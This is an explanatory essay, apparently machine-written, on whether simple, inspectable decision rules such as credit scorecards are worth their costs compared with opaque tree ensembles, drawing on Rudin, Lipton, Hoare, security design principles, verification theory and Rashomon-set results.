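# Transparent and obscure decision rules: are simpler, inspectable designs worth their costs?

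## What can and cannot be read from a decision rule

A decision rule is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a decision or a score. Banks use such rules to grant or refuse loans, doctors to estimate a patient's risk, and parole boards to estimate who will offend again. People write some rules by hand and use machine learning software to fit others to records of past cases. Rules for the same task can differ greatly in how much a person can learn by looking at them. One may fit on an index card, while another has thousands of branching conditions or is kept confidential by a company. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have argued over whether organisations should prefer readable rules for decisions that greatly affect people's lives, and what they would give up by doing so.

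### One loan, two rules

Consider an invented lender that makes small personal loans and wants to lend to people who will repay. It could use a scorecard, a rule that adds a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two years in the current job | +2 |
| No missed payment in the past twelve months | +3 |
| Debt payments above 40% of monthly income | −3 |
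| Account with the lender for at least three years | +1 |
| Approve if the total is | 4 or more |

Suppose an applicant, Anna, has held her job for four years, missed one payment last spring, spends 30% of her income on debts and has banked with the lender for five years. She gets 2 points for the job, nothing for her payment record, no deduction for debt and 1 point for the account. Her total is 3, and the lender refuses her. The sum takes a few seconds and shows why she was refused. Without the missed payment she would have had 6 points, and no other single change would have helped, because she already has every other point on the card.

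Four yes-or-no facts give sixteen possible combinations, and the card approves three of them. It rejects everyone with a missed payment or with debts above 40% of income, whatever their other answers. Anyone with the card can work this out by hand, even if the lender never meant to be so strict.

A scorecard is a weighted sum with few terms and whole-number weights, known technically as a sparse linear model with integer coefficients. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on fitting scorecards by computer, traces them back at least to the criminologist Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict how they would fare on parole. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes a textbook author on credit scoring who likes the format because a clerk can work out the score "using just addition".

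Suppose the lender uses a tree ensemble instead. A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number or a verdict, and an ensemble adds up the numbers, or counts the votes, of many trees. This one has 400 trees, each five tests deep, which makes 31 tests per tree and 12,400 in all. To decide Anna's case by hand, a reader would carry out 2,000 of those tests and add 400 numbers, which is tedious but possible. The reader would then know that her total was slightly below the threshold but have very little idea why. The missed payment might appear in 150 of the trees, combined with the age of the account in some and the size of the loan in others, sometimes helping her and sometimes not.

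Explaining an ensemble of trees can be hard even for a computer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation needed to explain one tree with that needed to explain many. For a single tree, software can quickly check whether a given set of facts settles the decision regardless of all the others, and can quickly find the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse it. For an ensemble, the first task is coNP-complete and the second is NP-complete, so no method can do either quickly for every ensemble unless P equals NP, which few experts expect. The difficulty remains even if each tree is tiny, but goes away if there are only a few trees. These are worst-case results, and a particular lender's ensemble may be easy to explain in this sense. They also concern only computation, so Anna may still not understand an explanation that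 software finds quickly.

### Objective, mechanism and individual reason

Anna wants to know why the lender turned her down. An engineer checking the rule wants to know its mechanism, the steps that lead from the facts to the decision. A regulator may care most about the rule's objective, which is what the lender built or trained it to achieve.

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) separates a decision rule's goal from its translation into something that a computer can measure. The lender wants to predict who will repay, but the closest measure in its records might be whether a borrower fell ninety days behind within two years, so it would train its rule on that. A measurable quantity used in place of what the designer cares about is called a proxy, and the choice of proxy can change who counts as a success. In an example that Loi and colleagues give, an airline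 wants to predict which customers it is losing. If it defines a lost customer as one who brought in no revenue this year, it counts people who flew on free promotional tickets as lost, but not if it also requires that the customer took no flights. Translating the goal into a measure also involves value judgements. A stadium that trains a face-recognition gate only to make as few errors as possible has decided, perhaps without noticing, that admitting a terrorist is no worse than turning away a fan.

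A reader can see a decision rule's full mechanism and still not know its objective. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, describes software that picks whole-number points for a scorecard to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for every item on the card. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) fits the same kind of card to maximise net benefit, which credits correct alarms and subtracts false ones at a rate that depends on the risk threshold. The two cards would look alike, and so would a card that a lender had fitted to its income from late fees. A reader might grow suspicious if missed payments earned points, but could only guess, because the target isn't written on the card.

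An organisation can also disclose what it trained a system to do, and on which data, even when nobody can follow the computation, as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. The social network X has disclosed different parts of its feed's decision rule at different times. When it released the feed's code in 2026, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that readers could see a weighted sum of predictions about what a user will do, but not what happens inside the neural network that makes the predictions. The weights in that sum are the closest thing to a statement of what the feed rewards. X had published them in 2023, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. A reply then counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much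 as 75. In 2026 X withheld the weights "for security reasons".

Lenders in the United States often disclose only the reason for an individual decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require them to give specific reasons for a refusal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau held in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving these reasons. The bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remained. Anna's lender can therefore write "missed payment in the past twelve months" and disclose nothing else. Loi and colleagues object that such a reason assumes that the lender should judge people by that fact. It also cannot reveal a pattern across many applicants, such as a postcode that works as a proxy for race. The lender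 could instead publish all 12,400 tests, which would give Anna the complete mechanism but no usable reason.

### Where obscurity comes from

Secrecy is the simplest source of obscurity, and publishing the rule removes it. New York City assigns pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers. Cofone and Strandburg describe how officials have kept details of the process from parents, citing trade secrets and the fear that families would game the system.

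It does not reduce the ensemble's obscurity, which comes from its size and the way its tests interact. The remedy, if there is one, is a different design. Cofone and Strandburg stress that the organisation chooses the type of model and so controls the amount of technical obscurity.

A rule may also be clear to specialists but not to anyone else. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces a short formula with decimal weights and an exponential, which a statistician can read at a glance but a loan officer may not understand. Converting the weights into points loses some precision but gives much the same rule in a form that anyone who can add can use. A rule can also be obscure for several reasons at once. For example, a vendor may keep an ensemble as a trade secret and sell it to an agency whose staff could not understand it even if they were allowed to see it.

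### Three senses of transparency

The word "transparent" is ambiguous. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguished three senses that researchers still use. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by these senses.

A rule is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. The scorecard easily meets this standard. Trees are a mixed case, because a tree can be enormous even when the path for any one applicant is short. A reader can then follow a single decision without understanding the whole tree. The benchmark study limits the depth of its trees for this reason.

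Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself. The usual example is an additive model, which sums one curve per input and sometimes a few terms for pairs of inputs. Each curve can be plotted separately, so a loan officer can check whether risk rises with debt where it should, even though few people could add up twenty curves in their heads. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes this to the absence of interactions in the basic form, where the effect of debt does not depend on the applicant's job. Lipton warns against reading too much into the parts. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

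Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model settles on a single best answer, but they have no such general guarantee for deep neural networks. This knowledge helps an engineer who must retrain a rule every month on new data, but Anna learns nothing from it.

No family of models is inherently readable. Lipton argues that a linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of the rule "approve if savings exceed the loan". An ordinary decision tree tests one quantity at a time against a fixed number, so it can only approximate this rule with a long series of tests, such as savings above 1,000, loan below 1,000, and savings above 2,000. A person could follow every test and still easily miss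 the simple comparison they approximate.

### Reading the rule or explaining it afterwards

An inspectable design is a rule that a person can read and check in the form in which it is used, without a separate explanation, such as the lender's scorecard. An opaque rule is one that people cannot read because it is secret, too complex, or both. Its owner can still offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the rule's decisions that a second method produces after the rule is built. For Anna, that method might make many small changes to her application, record the ensemble's output for each, and fit a simple formula to the results.

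Rudin holds that post-hoc explanations of a decision rule must be unfaithful somewhere, since an explanation that matched the rule everywhere could replace it. If a second model, built to explain the first, matches its output in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. Even where their outputs match, the two models may work differently. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone, falsely implying that the first relies on race. Lipton also warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead, but notes that they have the advantage of leaving the original rule's accuracy unchanged. He observes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way.

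### The costs and benefits in dispute

Critics say inspectable designs have four drawbacks, including lower accuracy and gaming. An inspectable rule may predict less accurately than the best opaque rule available, though researchers dispute how often the difference is large enough to matter. Applicants who know how a credit scorecard works may also change what it measures without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by asking for a higher credit limit to lower their debt ratio.

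The loss of trade secrets matters most to vendors. Some argue that if competitors can copy a published rule, nobody will pay to develop the next one. Rudin, who favours inspectable designs, concedes that a company could hardly keep charging for each prediction once its rule was public and only three lines long.

Design effort is easy to underrate, because the finished product looks so simple. In one formulation that Rudin gives, the computer looks for the rule with the lowest value of

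share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions.

With λ set at 0.01, a further condition is added only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule is hard because the number of candidate rules grows very quickly as inputs are added. Scorecards with whole-number points are similarly hard to find, and rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to produce a poor one. One physician who worked with Rudin spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand. Someone must also decide what counts as readable in the field, and many organisations employ no one with the training to do that.

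In favor of disclosure, Cofone and Strandburg argue that it lets people check that a system obeys the law, find errors and bias, and contest decisions about themselves. They add that officials and companies that decide on the public's behalf may serve their own interests instead, and that secrecy makes this harder to detect. Rudin points to the more everyday advantage of being able to correct for wrong information. A loan officer who learns that Anna's missed payment was the bank's own mistake can see that it counted exactly 3 points against her and adjust for it, but with the ensemble she would not know how much to adjust. Advocates also expect the faults of a readable rule to be easy to see, as when a count of sixteen cases revealed the strictness of the lender's card. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had expressed the same expectation about software in general when he contrasted two ways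 of designing it.

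## The argument from software design

Accepting the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, Tony Hoare described two ways of designing software in *The 1980 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1980). A designer can make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies". Hoare invented the fast sorting method Quicksort and a logic for proving programs correct. He began as a programmer at a small British computer manufacturer and later held chairs in Belfast and Oxford, according to Wolfson College's *Wolfson Emeritus Fellow Professor Sir Tony Hoare Dies* (2026).

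A reviewer can learn everything the lender's scorecard will ever do by listing its sixteen combinations. But if the reviewer tests the 400-tree ensemble on a thousand applications and notices nothing strange, they have learned only how it handles those thousand.

### Two projects at Elliott Brothers

Hoare's first big project at the manufacturer, Elliott Brothers, was a compiler for the language ALGOL 60. A compiler translates what a programmer writes into instructions for the machine. Before starting, he set himself four principles. One was that the compiler should reject every program that broke the language's grammar, and that any other program should give either a result or an error message its author could understand. Another was that the compiler should go through each program only once. He began with a small subset of the language, found ways to add features without breaking the principles,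 and ended up with nearly all of it. The firm delivered the first version in mid-1963, and many customers never complained about anything. Years later, the firm offered to let customers switch off a safety check to make programs run faster, and they unanimously asked to keep it.

The Elliott 503 Mark II software was much more ambitious. It was to include an assembler, a filing system, automatic management of memory and of input and output, and compilers for two languages. Fifteen programmers had eighteen months to write it. They missed the deadline of March 1965 and another in June. When Hoare looked into the project, he found that nobody had planned the use of main memory, because each programmer expected the automatic schemes to handle it. The company's own software filled the machine and left no room for customers' programs. The team tried to salvage the new ALGOL compiler, but it processed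 two characters a second, against about a thousand for the old one. Three weeks of work raised that to eight. The firm then abandoned the whole project, losing more than thirty man-years of programming.

Every manager had a different theory of what had gone wrong. Andrew St. Johnston, a general manager of the parent company, told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things he did not understand himself. Hoare at first thought this absurd, since no one person could understand so large a product, but he came to accept it. He divided the programmers into small teams, refused any feature that would take more than three months, and allowed nothing he did not understand himself. The teams began to deliver on time, and within a year the company had recovered.

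This is one engineer's account of two projects that also differed in size and in how closely he supervised them. The immediate cause of the failure was a shortage of memory, which a simple count would have revealed. St. Johnston's diagnosis is still plausible, because nobody was looking at the design as a whole and so nobody made the count.

Hoare saw something similar in the international working group on ALGOL. In October 1965 the group set aside Niklaus Wirth's draft of a modest successor language in favor of a short and rather incomprehensible proposal for a more ambitious one. Revised drafts arrived late, each longer than the last, and the experts in the group could not see their defects. The result was ALGOL 68. Hoare and other dissenters wrote in a minority report that it had failed as a tool for creating sophisticated programs reliably. Wirth's draft became ALGOL W, a forerunner of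 Pascal. Hoare's remark about the two ways of designing software comes from his account of this dispute.

Hoare called the simple way "far more difficult" and compared it to discovering the simple physical laws behind complex phenomena. The designer must also accept limited objectives and compromise where aims conflict, which Hoare thought no committee would do until it was too late. For the lender, this means that a simple rule takes more effort to design and may not do everything the lender wanted, such as telling a forgetful payer from an insolvent one. In return, Hoare promised reliability, which he thought even the richest organisation could not get any other way.

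### Secret keys and open designs

Security engineers reached a similar view. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which Gantmann and Akhawe give in English in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret shared by the two correspondents, has to stay hidden.

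In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave eight principles for protecting information on computers that many people share. The first was economy of mechanism, or keeping the design as small and simple as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* says that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more specifically that normal use will not reveal a flaw that lets intruders in, because ordinary users do not try improper routes. Reviewers therefore have to inspect the software line by line, and they can only do this well if there isn't much of it.

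Another of their principles, open design, was that the design should not be secret. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

The main difference between relying on a secret key and relying on a secret design is what happens after a leak. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will, a clause that Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget. If the enemy captures a key, the two officers who used it can agree on another without involving anyone else. But if an army's security depends on the design of its cipher machine, one captured machine exposes everyone's messages, and the army must design, build and distribute a new machine.

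Designers can also calculate how strong a key is, but nobody can calculate how long an enemy will take to steal or guess a design. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. Trying them all would take a person at a keyboard weeks, but a computer that tests a million a second would need less than half a second.

Obscurity can still help as an extra layer of protection. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that some people accustomed to military security agreed that protection should not depend on an attacker's ignorance, yet still wanted to keep the design secret. Secrecy makes an attack harder and raises the attacker's risk of being caught. This works only if the system would remain safe after a leak, and secrecy also prevents independent reviewers from examining the design. The makers of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, kept its ciphers secret for decades, until outside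 researchers published serious flaws in 2023.

The lender's scorecard has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can be changed without changing the design. Its points and threshold are the design, and if they leak, the lender cannot replace them without changing who gets a loan. A lender that hides its scorecard from applicants is therefore relying on a secret design, though applicants who can rearrange their own finances pose a different problem from codebreakers. Some organisations can keep the secret separate from the design. A tax office, for instance, can publish its rules and hide only which returns it will pick at random for audit.

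### Complexity that belongs to the problem

Designers may be less free to choose simplicity than Hoare suggested. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, distinguished between accidental difficulties, which come from programmers' tools, and essential ones, which belong to the problem. Hoare had met the accidental kind early on, when he found Quicksort very hard to explain. Once he learned about recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, he could write the method down elegantly. Brooks credited high-level programming languages, which removed many such difficulties, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But he thought the hard part was specifying, designing and testing software, which better notation would not make much easier. Removing all the accidental difficulties could make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties still took up more than nine-tenths of all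 effort.

Much of the essential complexity comes from outside institutions. A lender's software must handle the record formats of several credit bureaus and the laws of several jurisdictions, none of which its programmers can simplify. Brooks also warned that a description of software that leaves out its complexity often leaves out its essence. Physicists can use simplified models because what they ignore is not essential to the properties they study, but a payroll program that ignores an awkward tax rule pays people the wrong amount.

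Hoare accepted that ambitious uses of computers bring complexity. His remedy of limited objectives works when a designer can refuse requirements. He could do so at Elliott Brothers after the failure, but not in the ALGOL group. He and Brooks differed more clearly about Ada, a programming language sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Hoare thought its many features were dangerous and wanted to prune them. Six years later, Brooks called Ada perhaps over-rich, but not fatally so, because programmers could learn a working subset.

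The scorecard is simple partly because some decisions are made elsewhere. For example, the rule for whether a payment the bank lost counts as missed is in the software and staff manuals that supply the card's inputs, so an auditor who read only the card would not find it.

A design can also be simple to build but make more work for its users. Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better* gives the example of an interrupt that arrives while the operating system is halfway through a long task for a program. A programmer from MIT wanted the system to back out and restart the request automatically. Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, and the program had to check for it and try again. This kept Unix's own code simple but made more work for people writing programs for it. A strict scorecard can be simple in the same way if it rejects every unusual applicant and leaves loan officers to handle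 the appeals.

*The Rise of Worse is Better* (2016), a later summary of Gabriel's argument under the same title, says it caused immediate controversy when Gabriel, a designer of the language Common Lisp, first presented it at a conference in 1990. He held that designs like Unix win because people can build them quickly and run them on cheap machines, even if they provide only 50 to 80% of what users want. Users then improve them. He contrasted them with a "diamond-like jewel", a design that stays small but takes forever to finish and may be impossible to run fast. Gabriel thus agrees with Hoare about the effort such a design takes, and gives a reason to doubt that organisations in a hurry will make that effort. But he was explaining which designs spread, and admitted to caricaturing the worse-is-better philosophy on purpose. Hoare had already said that with enough money and determination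 people could sell almost any software, but could not make it reliable that way.

### Reliability without simplicity

By the 1990s even that claim looked doubtful. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) conceded that the problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted". Telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. He cited Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, of which only about ten were explained by software errors. Most of those ten came from a couple of cases where radiotherapy doses were calculated wrongly.

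Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering: design reviews, planned testing, the removal of errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. For example, programs that checked a system's records and reset suspicious entries had lengthened the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months. He compared software errors to two populations of mosquitoes. Programmers swat the ones that bite immediately and live with the ones that hardly ever bite. If users of a large system discover a hundred new errors a year, and each is so rare that it would not be expected to recur for five thousand years, the code contains roughly 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors, which hardly anyone notices.

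Simplicity still contributed to this success. Cheap memory and fast processors allowed designers to ban clever techniques that saved space or time but were hard to check. Hoare also credited automatic checks on data types, programming languages without arbitrary jumps, and modules that hide their inner workings from one another. These let a programmer check one part of a system that nobody understood as a whole, so by 1996 Hoare was defending the readability of the parts more than that of the whole system.

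His mosquito example is less reassuring when someone is looking for the rare errors. As Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out, an attacker searches for the faults that testing and everyday use don't reveal. Errors in decision rules can also go unnoticed. A telephone exchange that drops calls soon draws complaints, but when the lender wrongly refuses Anna, it never learns that she would have repaid, and she may not know that the rule was at fault. Debugging depends on somebody noticing the error, so it should work less well for a rule whose mistakes look like ordinary refusals.

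### Rules that nobody wrote line by line

Hoare and his critics were discussing software that people had written. Nobody wrote the 12,400 tests in the lender's ensemble, so no programmer can tell a manager what each test is for. The manager could not follow Hoare's rule from Elliott Brothers, except perhaps by understanding the training method and the data.

But software can also fit the points on a scorecard, and if the designer restricts the search to readable rules, a loan officer can read the result as easily as one written by a colleague. The argument about simplicity therefore applies partly to learned rules, since a reader can find out exactly what the card does and strike out a line that is absurd or illegal.

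But the reader cannot see that the card has no deficiencies. A program is deficient if it fails to do what its specification requires, and a full specification for lending would have to identify which applicants will repay. Lenders learn from past cases because they have no such specification. No one can tell from reading the card, however short it is, whether a missed payment should deduct 3 points or 2.

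Some writers have argued that Rice's theorem is a mathematical barrier to checking opaque software at all. The theorem concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. *Rice's Theorem* states that for every nontrivial property of computable functions, meaning one that some of them have and others do not, no general procedure can determine whether the function an arbitrary machine computes has that property.

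*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, sets out why no procedure can correctly judge the safety of every program. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect test for safety would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and mathematicians have long known that no procedure can do that.

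In 2022 a user called rwallace argued on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that the theorem makes it pointless to build an arbitrarily complex and opaque system and try to verify it afterwards, since no test can classify every program as friendly or unfriendly. He said developers should instead verify a system as they design and build it, which he said software engineers already do.

A commenter replied that the theorem would equally rule out pocket calculators. Someone could write a program that adds *a* and *b* correctly unless some unrelated machine stops within *a* steps, in which case the answer is one too low. The program always adds correctly only if the unrelated machine runs forever, and there may be no way to find that out, but nobody builds calculators like this. The commenter also thought that programs could be checked after the fact if the checker was allowed to answer "I don't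 know" in contrived cases, and that neural networks have too much structure to count as arbitrary programs.

The commenter was right about the theorem, and CSER likewise points out that engineers need to reason about particular programs and can write them to make this easier. A more recent impossibility proof is also compatible with this point. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, shows that no algorithm can be infallible, complete and tractable all at once when certifying the safe behaviour of a highly expressive general AI. The proof does not rule out a checker that is quick and never wrong but sometimes gives no verdict.

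Rwallace's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem, and it is sensible for software that someone can still redesign. The theorem hardly matters for the lender, because both of its rules take a fixed list of facts, do a fixed amount of arithmetic and stop. A computer could in principle check each rule on every possible applicant. The only problem with the ensemble is that this might take far too long.

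### Checking the purpose instead

Joshua Kroll, then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought critics of opaque systems paid too much attention to mechanism. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose it for a purpose and judged it good enough. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how anyone knows that the system meets its goals. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Disclosing the source code, in his view, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the system. He considers it malpractice on the organisation's part when it cannot answer such questions.

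This supplies something a scorecard lacks, since a scorecard's points do not show what the lender was trying to achieve. Kroll also gives a hypothetical lending example in which a model learns that well-dressed people have higher incomes and repay more often. But good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant can borrow a suit. Kroll says a critical review should reject such a model.

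To reject it, though, the reviewers must first discover that it relies on clothes. On a scorecard, they would see a line such as "well dressed, +2". If an opaque rule uses video interviews, they would have to suspect clothing specifically, then test the same applicants in different outfits. Kroll accepts that understanding some systems may take careful experiments or new data, and that the people who need the design records generally cannot get them. His method works best for a regulator with legal powers and a list of suspicions, and helps Anna much less.

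### A short statement with a machine-checked proof

Hoare spent much of his career on a way to trust a program without making all of it simple. The idea is to write a short statement of what the program should do and then prove that the program does it. In a 1969 paper, quoted in Tušil's *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, he held that one can in principle deduce every property of a program from its text.

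In the Turing lecture, Hoare credited Alan Turing with an early version of this argument. In a 1949 talk, Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the clerk has written down only the final answer, the checker must go through the whole sum at one sitting, but if the clerk has also written down each column's total and the carries, the checker can verify each column separately. A programmer can provide something similar by adding assertions, which Hoare's *Assertions* defines as formulas placed where they will always be true. Hoare later said this helps because each line of a proof depends on at most two earlier lines, which are cited explicitly, whereas the correctness of a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

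A program's specification can be much shorter than the program. A specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Anyone can understand this without knowing how Quicksort works. The report that defined ALGOL 60 was only 21 pages long, and Hoare recalled that it contained enough information to write a compiler without speaking to the language's designers.

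The proof, by contrast, can be too long and difficult for most people to read. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is more than a hundred pages long, and only specialists can follow it.

If a computer program checks every step of a proof, nobody has to read the proof to trust it, whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote it. People still have to trust the checking program and read the statement being proved, including its definitions. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The computer would then correctly verify a proof that a useless program meets its specification. Hoare's demand for obvious simplicity still applies, but to the statement, which is usually far shorter than the program.

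Programmers have used this approach on large systems, and CSER mentions a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented. The lender could use it for some purposes too. For example, it could state that no applicant should do worse for having less debt, and have software try to prove this for the ensemble. The proof might be slow to find, given what Bassan and colleagues showed about reasoning over many trees, but a regulator could read the statement in a few seconds. The lender cannot do the same for its main aim, which is to approve the people who will repay. That aim is just as easy to read, but no proof about a rule can establish that the rule achieves it, because that depends on what borrowers later do.

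## Mathematical results on when a simple rule loses nothing

Mathematicians can study when the best short scorecard will predict about as well as the best rule of any kind, though they cannot prove that a scorecard will pick the right borrowers. The statistician Breiman (2001) thought a simple rule would seldom do as well. He wrote that accuracy and simplicity are "in conflict" in prediction. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave a random forest, in which 50 or 100 trees vote, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his tests, using a forest instead of a single tree cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

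Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. He had found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on new cases, and that one large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025) sides with Hoadley in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and says that such results are the norm wherever outcomes depend partly on chance.

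She thinks Breiman set the standard for simple models too low. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses its tests by rules of thumb without searching for the best overall tree, so a good tree of the same size may exist even when CART produces a mediocre one. His other simple models were linear, so they could only represent risk as rising or falling steadily with age. In an additive model, the risk of rearrest can fall with age and then level off.

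Rudin's main reply uses an observation from Breiman's own paper. An analyst who wants a formula that uses five of 30 variables can choose the five in about 140,000 ways, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. Rudin argues that if a problem has many good models, some of them are likely to be readable.

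### Counting the near-best rules

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into definitions. Take a class *F* of rules, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Write L(f) for the share of past cases that rule f gets wrong, and f* for the rule in the class that gets the fewest wrong. For a chosen margin θ,

Rashomon set = all rules f in *F* with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

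Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of *F*.

With θ at 0.01, the set contains every rule within one percentage point of the best. If the class is infinite, volumes replace counts.

Suppose the lender knows only two yes-or-no facts about each applicant, x and z, and that the four combinations are equally common:

| x | z | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
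| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The most accurate of the sixteen ways to assign a yes or no to these four cells is to predict repayment only when x is 1. This is right (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.70) ÷ 4 = 65% of the time. Also using z cannot improve accuracy, because although an applicant with z = 1 is ten percentage points more likely to repay than one with the same x and z = 0, the difference never moves the chance of repayment across one half.

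Reversing the prediction in either middle cell lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, and reversing it in the top or bottom cell lowers it by 10. With θ at 0.05, the Rashomon set therefore has three members: "x", "x and z", and "x or z". The ratio is 3/16, or about 19%.

### How noise enlarges the set

Suppose a quarter of the outcomes behind these figures, chosen at random, were recorded the wrong way round. The true repayment rates would then be 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. With accurate records, the rule "x" would be right 80% of the time, and reversing a middle cell would lower accuracy by 10 points instead of 5. No other rule would be within 5 points of the best, and the ratio would be only 1/16. The recording mistakes halved every difference in accuracy between rules, which brought two more rules into the set. More generally, if a share ρ of outcomes is flipped at random, a rule whose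 true error is L appears to have an error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L, so every gap between rules is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

Noise in this sense includes real chance as well as bad records. A borrower may lose a job or fall ill after the loan, and nothing on the application form predicts it. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how such noise leads analysts to simpler models. It makes a rule's error rate vary more from one sample of cases to the next. In the clerk's example, the variance of the error on a single case rises from 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 to 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23. A rule that did well on past cases is then more likely to disappoint on new ones. The main term in their bound on the disappointment is

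√(2σ² × ln(N/δ) ÷ n),

where σ² is the largest variance among the near-best rules, N the number of those rules, n the number of past cases and δ the chance that the bound fails.

An analyst who tests candidate rules on held-out cases will notice the gap and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets and found that the best tree depth fell as they added noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 restatement of the argument, points out that even if the argument stops at this step, the analyst already has a simpler rule.

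Near-best rules make up a larger share of a simpler class. As trees get deeper, the number of possible trees grows much faster than the number of near-best ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for fully grown trees under two conditions. Every leaf of a near-best tree must get clearly more cases right than wrong, and there must be enough weak inputs that no near-best tree uses only those. They also computed the share of near-best rules for 19 real datasets, and it fell as the class became more complex.

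They concede that the link between noise and the number of good rules rests more on experiments than on tight theorems. Their argument also weakens as data accumulates. With a hundred times as many past cases, the formula's bound is about a tenth as large, so the analyst has less reason to give up the complex class. Noise still narrows the gaps between rules however many records there are, but a bank with millions of loans can measure much smaller gaps than a clinic with 500 patients.

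### From many good rules to a simple one

A large Rashomon set doesn't help a reader if every rule in it is a 400-tree ensemble. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore consider a simple class inside a complex one, such as scorecards inside all linear models. Suppose at least one simple rule comes within γ of the complex class's lowest error on future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the best simple rule's error on n past cases will exceed that lowest error by at most γ + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2n). With 10,000 past loans and 99% confidence, the square-root term is about 1.5 percentage points. Because the simple class is small, past error is also a better guide to future error.

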